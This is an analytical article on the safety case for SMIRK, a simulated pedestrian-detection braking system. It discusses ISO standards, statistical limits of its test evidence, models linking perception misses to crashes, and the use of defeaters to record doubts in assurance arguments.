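The most important difference from the earlier work is that SMIRK has to brake for pedestrians as well as detect them, so its safety case includes simulated drives as evidence.

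### What the ISO documents require

Carmakers also have to consider standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, on *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when a camera can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

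Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. The rating runs from A to D, with D the most demanding, or is "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* against reading QM as "no safety evidence needed". In their example, a car mistakes a road next to a motorway for the motorway and offers hands-off driving there. The hazard is rated QM, but ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because people could be hurt and the driver might not regain control.

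The ratings also show why SMIRK's two hazards might need different limits. If both belong to the highest severity class, a missed pedestrian that the driver can easily avoid would rate between QM and B, depending on how often the situation arises. Ghost braking that no driver can counteract would rate between A and D. This fits SMIRK's much stricter limit on false positives, although Borg and colleagues didn't derive the limits this way.

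ISO 21448 requires two kinds of test evidence. Verification has to show that the system handles the hazardous scenarios its developers know about. In validation, the developers look for hazardous scenarios they don't know about and estimate how likely the car is to meet one. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the system and repeat the analysis.

To decide what is too high, they choose an acceptance criterion. For example, the system might have to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, or prevent more harm than it causes. They turn this into validation targets, which are measurable goals for simulation, test tracks or public roads. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. By the same calculation as for fatal crashes, a company would need about 3 million kilometres without such an event to be 95% confident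 of meeting the target. SMIRK's scripted drives verify known scenarios but provide little evidence about unknown ones, which is one reason Borg and colleagues want to add search-based testing.

As Borg and colleagues note, the standard leaves each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that there is enough of it.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 supplements the two standards when a system contains AI. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it requires links in both directions between each AI safety requirement and the corresponding data requirements. Developers must test the AI system on its own, including the model and the code that runs before and after it, then check that its safety requirements are effective in the larger system. They must also monitor it in use and have any modified version approved again before release. Under these requirements, SMIRK's plausibility rules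 and a detector retrained on road workers would also need test evidence.

Developers still choose the numbers and can easily get them wrong. Abbaspour and colleagues show how to derive requirements for a module that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. One requirement is at least 99% correct answers and no more than one wrong answer in ten hours. At five answers per second, the module gives 180,000 answers in ten hours, so the 99% threshold allows 1,800 errors, while the ten-hour limit allows one. Unless a long run of wrong answers counts as a single error, a module could easily meet the 99% threshold and still far exceed the ten-hour limit.

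ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems of levels 3 and 4, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions. It does not cover SMIRK, a level 1 system that only assists a driver. A company that used a similar detector in a self-driving car would have to fit the detector's test results into a safety argument for the whole vehicle, and that argument could not rely on a driver to make up for a missed pedestrian.

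The three documents differ in status. ISO 21448 was still a draft during SMIRK's development and became a full international standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, and ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification. ISO uses these two forms when a subject is still developing or an agreed standard isn't yet possible. It normally first reviews both within three years of publication, and as of late 2026 neither document has reached that deadline.

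## How strong the safety argument from tests is

A safety case can contain every required document and still give weak reasons to believe that the system is safe. Without its documents, the argument from SMIRK's tests to its safety comes down to five premises:

1. The test data represent the ODD.
2. The tests check the requirements as written, and SMIRK passes them.
3. There are enough tests to rule out luck.
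4. A car whose perception component meets these requirements is safe enough.
5. The software and conditions in the tests match those in use.

The conclusion that SMIRK is acceptably safe in use depends on all five premises. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 59%.

### Eight figures as a whole population

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the conditions a system will actually meet. For example, a car designed for clear weather may still run into fog. They compare test data only with the part of the target domain that lies inside the ODD, so even a perfect match gives no evidence about how the car will perform in fog.

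For SMIRK, the definition of the ODD supports the first premise better than the comparison with accident statistics does. Borg and colleagues decided which pedestrians belong to the ODD by going through the simulator's catalogue. The eight figures are therefore the whole population rather than a sample, and all eight appear somewhere in the data.

This defence works, but it limits the conclusion to the eight figures in the catalogue. These include no girls or female road workers, and the results are not evidence about anyone outside the catalogue. The independent results are even more limited, because Infotiv's engineers tested only three of the eight figures.

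The match with accident statistics is also weaker evidence than it looks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that test data and the reference for judging them often come from the same source and share its gaps. Borg and colleagues designed their data to resemble fatal accidents in Sweden and then compared them with those same accidents, so a good match mostly confirms that the scripts did what the developers intended. The match also covers only age and sex. Just the scripts for crossing pedestrians produce 4,480 cases, and nobody knows how often each of these occurs on a country road.

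### The 1% limit that became 3%

SMIRK's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the testers applied a limit of 3%. With the safety cage on, 3,499 of the 152,090 sequences in the verification data (2.3%) had two or more misses. The written requirement allows about 1,520.

The 3% may be a mistake, or the team may have changed the limit during the project and forgotten to update the text. Borg and colleagues keep SMIRK's documents in a public repository that records every change, so an assessor could look for the limit that applied when Infotiv ran the tests. A team that relaxes a limit before testing needs to justify the change, but if it relaxes the limit after seeing a result of 2.3%, the pass does not support the safety argument.

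Two misses in half a second can do more harm than a 0.2-second delay, because most of these misses come from the safety cage, and SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the cage has rejected it. The car would lose only 0.2 seconds if the detector had just missed the object briefly. This is also the only requirement that deals with how misses cluster in time, so it is a bad one to relax without explanation.

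Other requirements don't fit their tests exactly either. The limits on misses and false positives apply to objects with a time to collision below 4 seconds. The car is parked in the test images, so the only pedestrians who meet that condition are those walking towards it from less than 16 metres away. The testers sensibly used distance limits instead, but the requirements, taken literally, exclude nearly all the images. The requirement to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance" has no numerical limit, so no miss rate for the road worker could clearly violate it.

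The developers could fix these drafting faults in an afternoon. Until they do, the claim that "all requirements are met" is true only under the testers' interpretation of the requirements.

### What 13 drives without ghost braking prove

SMIRK never braked for an object in its 13 scripted object drives. Suppose that every encounter with such an object has the same probability $p$ of ghost braking and that encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ drives without ghost braking is then

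$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the largest $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 13$ this gives 20.6%. A car that braked for one object in five would complete 13 drives without ghost braking about once in 18 attempts. The testers would need 299 drives without ghost braking to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

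Even the 21% bound is valid only if the drives are a random sample of encounters, but the testers chose them to cover pairs of features, regardless of how often each scenario happens. The drives also involve only four shapes. If the shape determines whether SMIRK brakes, the 13 drives are closer to four trials, for which the bound is 53%. Repeating the drives with speeds and distances changed by up to 10% adds no new shapes.

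The model tests offer some support here, since the safety cage rejected every image of a basic shape that the detector mistook for a person, but those images show the same four shapes.

For tests on real roads, engineers use distance in place of the number of drives. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the calculation that ISO 21448 gives for emergency brakes. It works like the earlier one for fatal crashes. If $A$ is the acceptable number of events per kilometre and $\alpha$ the accepted risk of error, the distance that a company has to drive without an event is

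$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

The standard's example takes $A$ from human drivers, so the brake should not cause unintended braking more often than people cause rear-end collisions. If people cause one every 2 million kilometres, a company has to drive 6 million kilometres without a single unintended braking to be 95% confident. If it decides in advance to tolerate one event, it has to drive about 9.5 million. It can't simply extend the test after a failure, because every extra chance to pass makes it more likely that an unsafe brake passes.

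The calculation assumes a constant rate, independent events and routes that cover the relevant situations. It is also pessimistic, since most unintended braking hurts nobody. Betschinske and colleagues describe a correction that divides the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that one event leads to harm:

$$R = \frac{A}{P(\text{exposed}) \cdot P(\text{uncontrollable}) \cdot P(\text{severe})}$$

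The second probability applies to cases where someone is exposed, and the third to cases that nobody can control. Suppose another car is following closely in a quarter of cases, its driver fails to react in a fifth of those, and every resulting collision counts as severe. The acceptable rate of unintended braking is then 20 times higher, and the required test distance falls from 6 million to 300,000 kilometres.

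This calculation doesn't work for SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD), which contains no other traffic. Nobody can hit the car from behind, so almost any amount of ghost braking would be acceptable. ISO 21448 avoids this absurd result by requiring the hazard analysis to cover situations outside the ODD.

Another way to reduce road testing is to multiply the rate at which the car meets a trigger by the probability that it reacts wrongly. If a car met one confusing object every 1,000 kilometres, SMIRK's bound of 21% would allow one ghost braking about every 4,900 kilometres, far short of 2 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten such methods and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. They call their ratings subjective. The supplier Continental funded the work, but it would presumably have preferred the opposite conclusion because it pays for test drives.

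### Why 208,884 images are not 208,884 trials

The 208,884 verification images provide less evidence than 208,884 separate scenes would, because they come from 1,848 pedestrian scenarios, 616 for each of three figures, and 40 scenarios with shapes. Each pedestrian scenario supplies about 112 images, taken a tenth of a second apart. If the component misses someone in one image, it will often miss the same person in the next because hardly anything has changed.

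In the published counts, the component with its safety cage missed 2,972 of 152,186 pedestrians within 80 metres, or 2.0%. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. Allowing for the road worker's much higher miss rate raises the expected share to about 1.2%. The actual share is 2.3%, so the misses also cluster within the images of each pedestrian figure.

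Ignoring this makes the results look much more precise than they are. The miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2%, and the usual formula for 92,592 independent images gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. But the component missed the businesswoman in about 0.3% of images at that distance, the child in 0.8% and the road worker in 8.4%. If these three are a sample of people in general, a rough 95% interval for the average miss rate runs from 0 to 14%. Three values are too few to make the 14% reliable, but the data clearly don't establish that the rate for people in general is below 7%.

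Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of images in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between images in the same cluster. If each figure is a cluster of about 69,600 images and the correlation is only 0.01, the whole set is worth about 300 independent images.

A defender of SMIRK could argue that the eight human figures in the catalogue are the whole population, so there is no wider public to make estimates about and no sampling error between people. The road worker's 8.4% would then be a fact about one of the eight people SMIRK has to recognise.

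### From missed frames to crashes

The fourth premise connects the component's performance to the car's safety. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that published safety cases mostly skip this step. It takes two sample claims from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of images. Nothing in the template explains how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

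Their own method starts from the vehicle. Engineers set a budget for crashes caused by perception errors and divide it among *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. Part of the budget stays in reserve for patterns that nobody has listed. The risk from one pattern is a product:

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{scenario, errors}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{scenario})$$

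The engineers split the middle factor by conditions that make perception harder without changing how the car should drive, such as crowded scenes. They then work out what miss rate per frame would keep the total within budget. They can also do the calculation in reverse, using measured miss rates to find a bound on crashes.

Salay and colleagues tried the upward version on a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. It has a lidar detector that runs ten times per second. A tracker remembers the vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Physics and simulation showed that an interruption of braking by 0.48 seconds, about five frames, could then make a crash unavoidable. The detector therefore has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts 55 frames at most. If $p$ is the miss rate per frame and misses are independent, the chance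 of this is at most

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^l(1-p)^{55-l}$$

They estimated $p$ from KITTI's street scenes, using its upper bound at 99% confidence.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on 14 or more misses in an approach | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

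Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the combined risk because there were only 67 crowded frames. They make up at most 4.3% of all scenes, and the detector did slightly better in them than in the others. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the combined bound would fall by almost 90%. The method would be useful even if a team used it only to decide which data to collect next.

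The final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, plus an unspecified amount for all other patterns. For a car travelling at 40 km/h and processing 36,000 frames per hour, this allows one crash every 126 hours, or about every 5,000 kilometres. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, put the accident rate of an average driver in Germany at around 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is almost 800 times lower. The detector is probably much safer than the calculation shows, because Salay and colleagues made several pessimistic assumptions, including a stopped vehicle at every intersection and a crash after any 14 misses.

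One assumption is optimistic and could outweigh the others. Salay and colleagues treat misses in successive frames as independent, but concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognises 1 in 1,000 stopped cars, the average miss rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which no one would notice in a figure of 5.2%. But the probability of missing a stopped car throughout an approach rises by 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the combined bound.

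SMIRK's road worker example shows how much this matters. A car travelling at 45 km/h first checks the camera when the worker is standing 50 metres ahead. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres to stop, so SMIRK could miss him in 32 consecutive frames and still avoid him. If misses are independent and occur in 8.4% of frames, the chance of 32 in a row is about 1 in 10³⁴. But if the safety cage rejects the first detection, SMIRK ignores him for good. If the rejections are spread evenly over the images, that happens in about 8% of encounters. SMIRK braked for him in all four scripted drives, but a system with an 8% failure rate would do so about 70% of the time.

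The best objection to this is that SMIRK only assists a driver, who can still brake. If drivers prevented nine out of ten of these collisions, the 8% would fall to 0.8%. Borg and colleagues therefore rate a missed pedestrian as easy to control, but they don't report how often drivers would react in time. The objection also doesn't apply to ghost braking.

### A model of the whole drive

Popov and colleagues model residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, over thousands of hours of driving. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars change state. When there is a hazard, the perception system may overlook it, or the *driving policy*, the software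 that chooses the response, may fail.

With a perfect driving policy and a perception system that at first overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 0.1%. It was ten times lower when perception overlooked one hazard in 10,000. Equally probable perception failures did more harm between intersections than at them in fast driving, and the reverse in slow driving. A uniform limit such as SMIRK's 7% does not reflect how the harm varies with speed and location.

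Failures of the driving policy had a larger effect. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident reached 1.2%. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. This does not show that perception matters little, because in the experiments on perception alone, the car always detects an overlooked hazard eventually, and no accident can happen before it does. In fast driving between intersections, detection takes an average of 0.8 seconds. The experiments therefore do not cover a pedestrian whom SMIRK rejects permanently. The inputs for perception and policy failures also differ in kind, since the first is a probability per hazard and the second is a rate over time.

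Both models replace a vague inference with numbers that someone can dispute. Neither yet supplies a figure that would justify SMIRK's limits.

### The tested software and the software in use

SMIRK's developers wrote it in Python for easy access to machine-learning libraries. They acknowledge that a real car would need a different language, such as C with the MISRA C coding rules for safety-critical software. Rewriting SMIRK this way would replace all the ordinary code around the two networks, and the old test results would not apply to the new code. The developers also tested SMIRK alone, although they designed it for a car with other assistance systems that share its sensors and brakes.

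Borg and colleagues believe that SMIRK's requirements would carry over to real vehicles and that data management and deployment would change the most. That is plausible, but it gives this premise little support, because those two stages produced the images and the simulated drives.

Repairing SMIRK would leave it without independent test data, even inside the simulator. If the developers retrained both networks with the road worker, they could no longer use that figure to test how SMIRK handles unfamiliar people, and the catalogue has no ninth figure to replace it. The other verification images would no longer be independent either, because their results prompted the change. The team would have to build new figures before anyone could independently verify the new version.

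A team can sometimes reuse earlier work. In Salay and colleagues' method, retraining the detector usually changes only the per-frame miss rates in the calculation. Betschinske and colleagues describe how a company can run recordings from an older car through its new software, which provides many kilometres at little cost. The company has to show that the older car's data are equivalent to what the new one will receive, which they list as an open problem.

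### Keeping a record of doubts

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety argument a *defeater*. A systematic search for defeaters is central to Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that conventional safety cases had been working poorly for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and SMIRK provides an example of each:

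- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. SMIRK's 2.3% of bad sequences rebuts the claim that the component meets the written 1% limit.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the near-identical images behind the miss rates.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound. The developers borrowed the figure behind the 7% limit from an example, so meeting the limit doesn't make the car safe.

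Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that developers must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. The procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported if a defeater against it survives investigation. SMIRK's closest equivalent is its erroneous behaviour log, which lists wrong outputs rather than gaps in the safety argument.

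*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised a defeater, which assumption it depends on and how serious it is. A card for the road worker might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The component misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Defeater | It misses the road worker in about 8.4% of images at that distance |
| Rationale | The autoencoder learned only from people in casual or business clothes |
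| Underlying assumption | The limit applies to each type of pedestrian and not just to the average |
| Severity | High, because SMIRK ignores a rejected person permanently |

A developer who wants to dismiss this defeater has to argue against the assumption, and a reviewer can then judge whether the average is the right standard.

A score based on such records can overstate confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such score, the *Baconian probability*, which gives the number of resolved defeaters next to the total. A team that resolves nine out of ten scores 9|10. If it then adds 40 trivial doubts and resolves them all, it scores 49|50, although the one serious doubt is still unresolved. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" entries. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed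 ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can capture confidence. They look separately at the positive argument, the defeaters and the doubts that remain.

Chen and colleagues say the method's unsolved problems include how to measure confidence, how to manage residual doubts, and confirmation bias. Confirmation bias seems the hardest to fix. Developers who write their own list of doubts will naturally think first of those they can answer, which is a good reason to let outsiders write it.

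### Accuracy figures or diverse evidence

Borg and colleagues cite two 2020 papers on safety cases for perception. Willers and colleagues argued that accuracy measures can't determine whether a perception system is safe, and that it remains unclear how to decide when a safety case has dealt with a concern sufficiently. Schwalbe and colleagues stressed the importance of diverse evidence. Borg and colleagues claim that the evidence for SMIRK is sufficient, pointing to its 34 artefacts, which cover much more than the model's accuracy.

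Willers and colleagues are right that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge safety. A miss rate of 8.4% per image could mean that SMIRK practically never fails to brake for the road worker or that it fails once in 12 encounters, depending on how the misses cluster and how the safety cage handles them. Salay and colleagues' method is consistent with this view, because it can relate accuracy figures to crashes only by adding the tracker's memory, the physics of braking and the frequency of each scenario.

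Combining different kinds of evidence can fill these gaps if each kind would fail for different reasons. Suppose that two kinds of test each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous faults escape both. But if 5% of dangerous faults cannot show up in the simulator, no combination of simulated tests will find them. Betschinske and colleagues make a similar point about redundant sensors, which justify less testing only if they have no failure modes in common.

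By this standard, SMIRK's evidence is less diverse than one might expect from 34 artefacts. Many of them are specifications, templates and written arguments, and the results for the detector, the safety cage and the braking car all come from one simulator with eight human figures. Its developers would learn more from running the component on a few hundred recordings of a car approaching real people, some of them in work clothes, than from another 200,000 images made with the same scripts.
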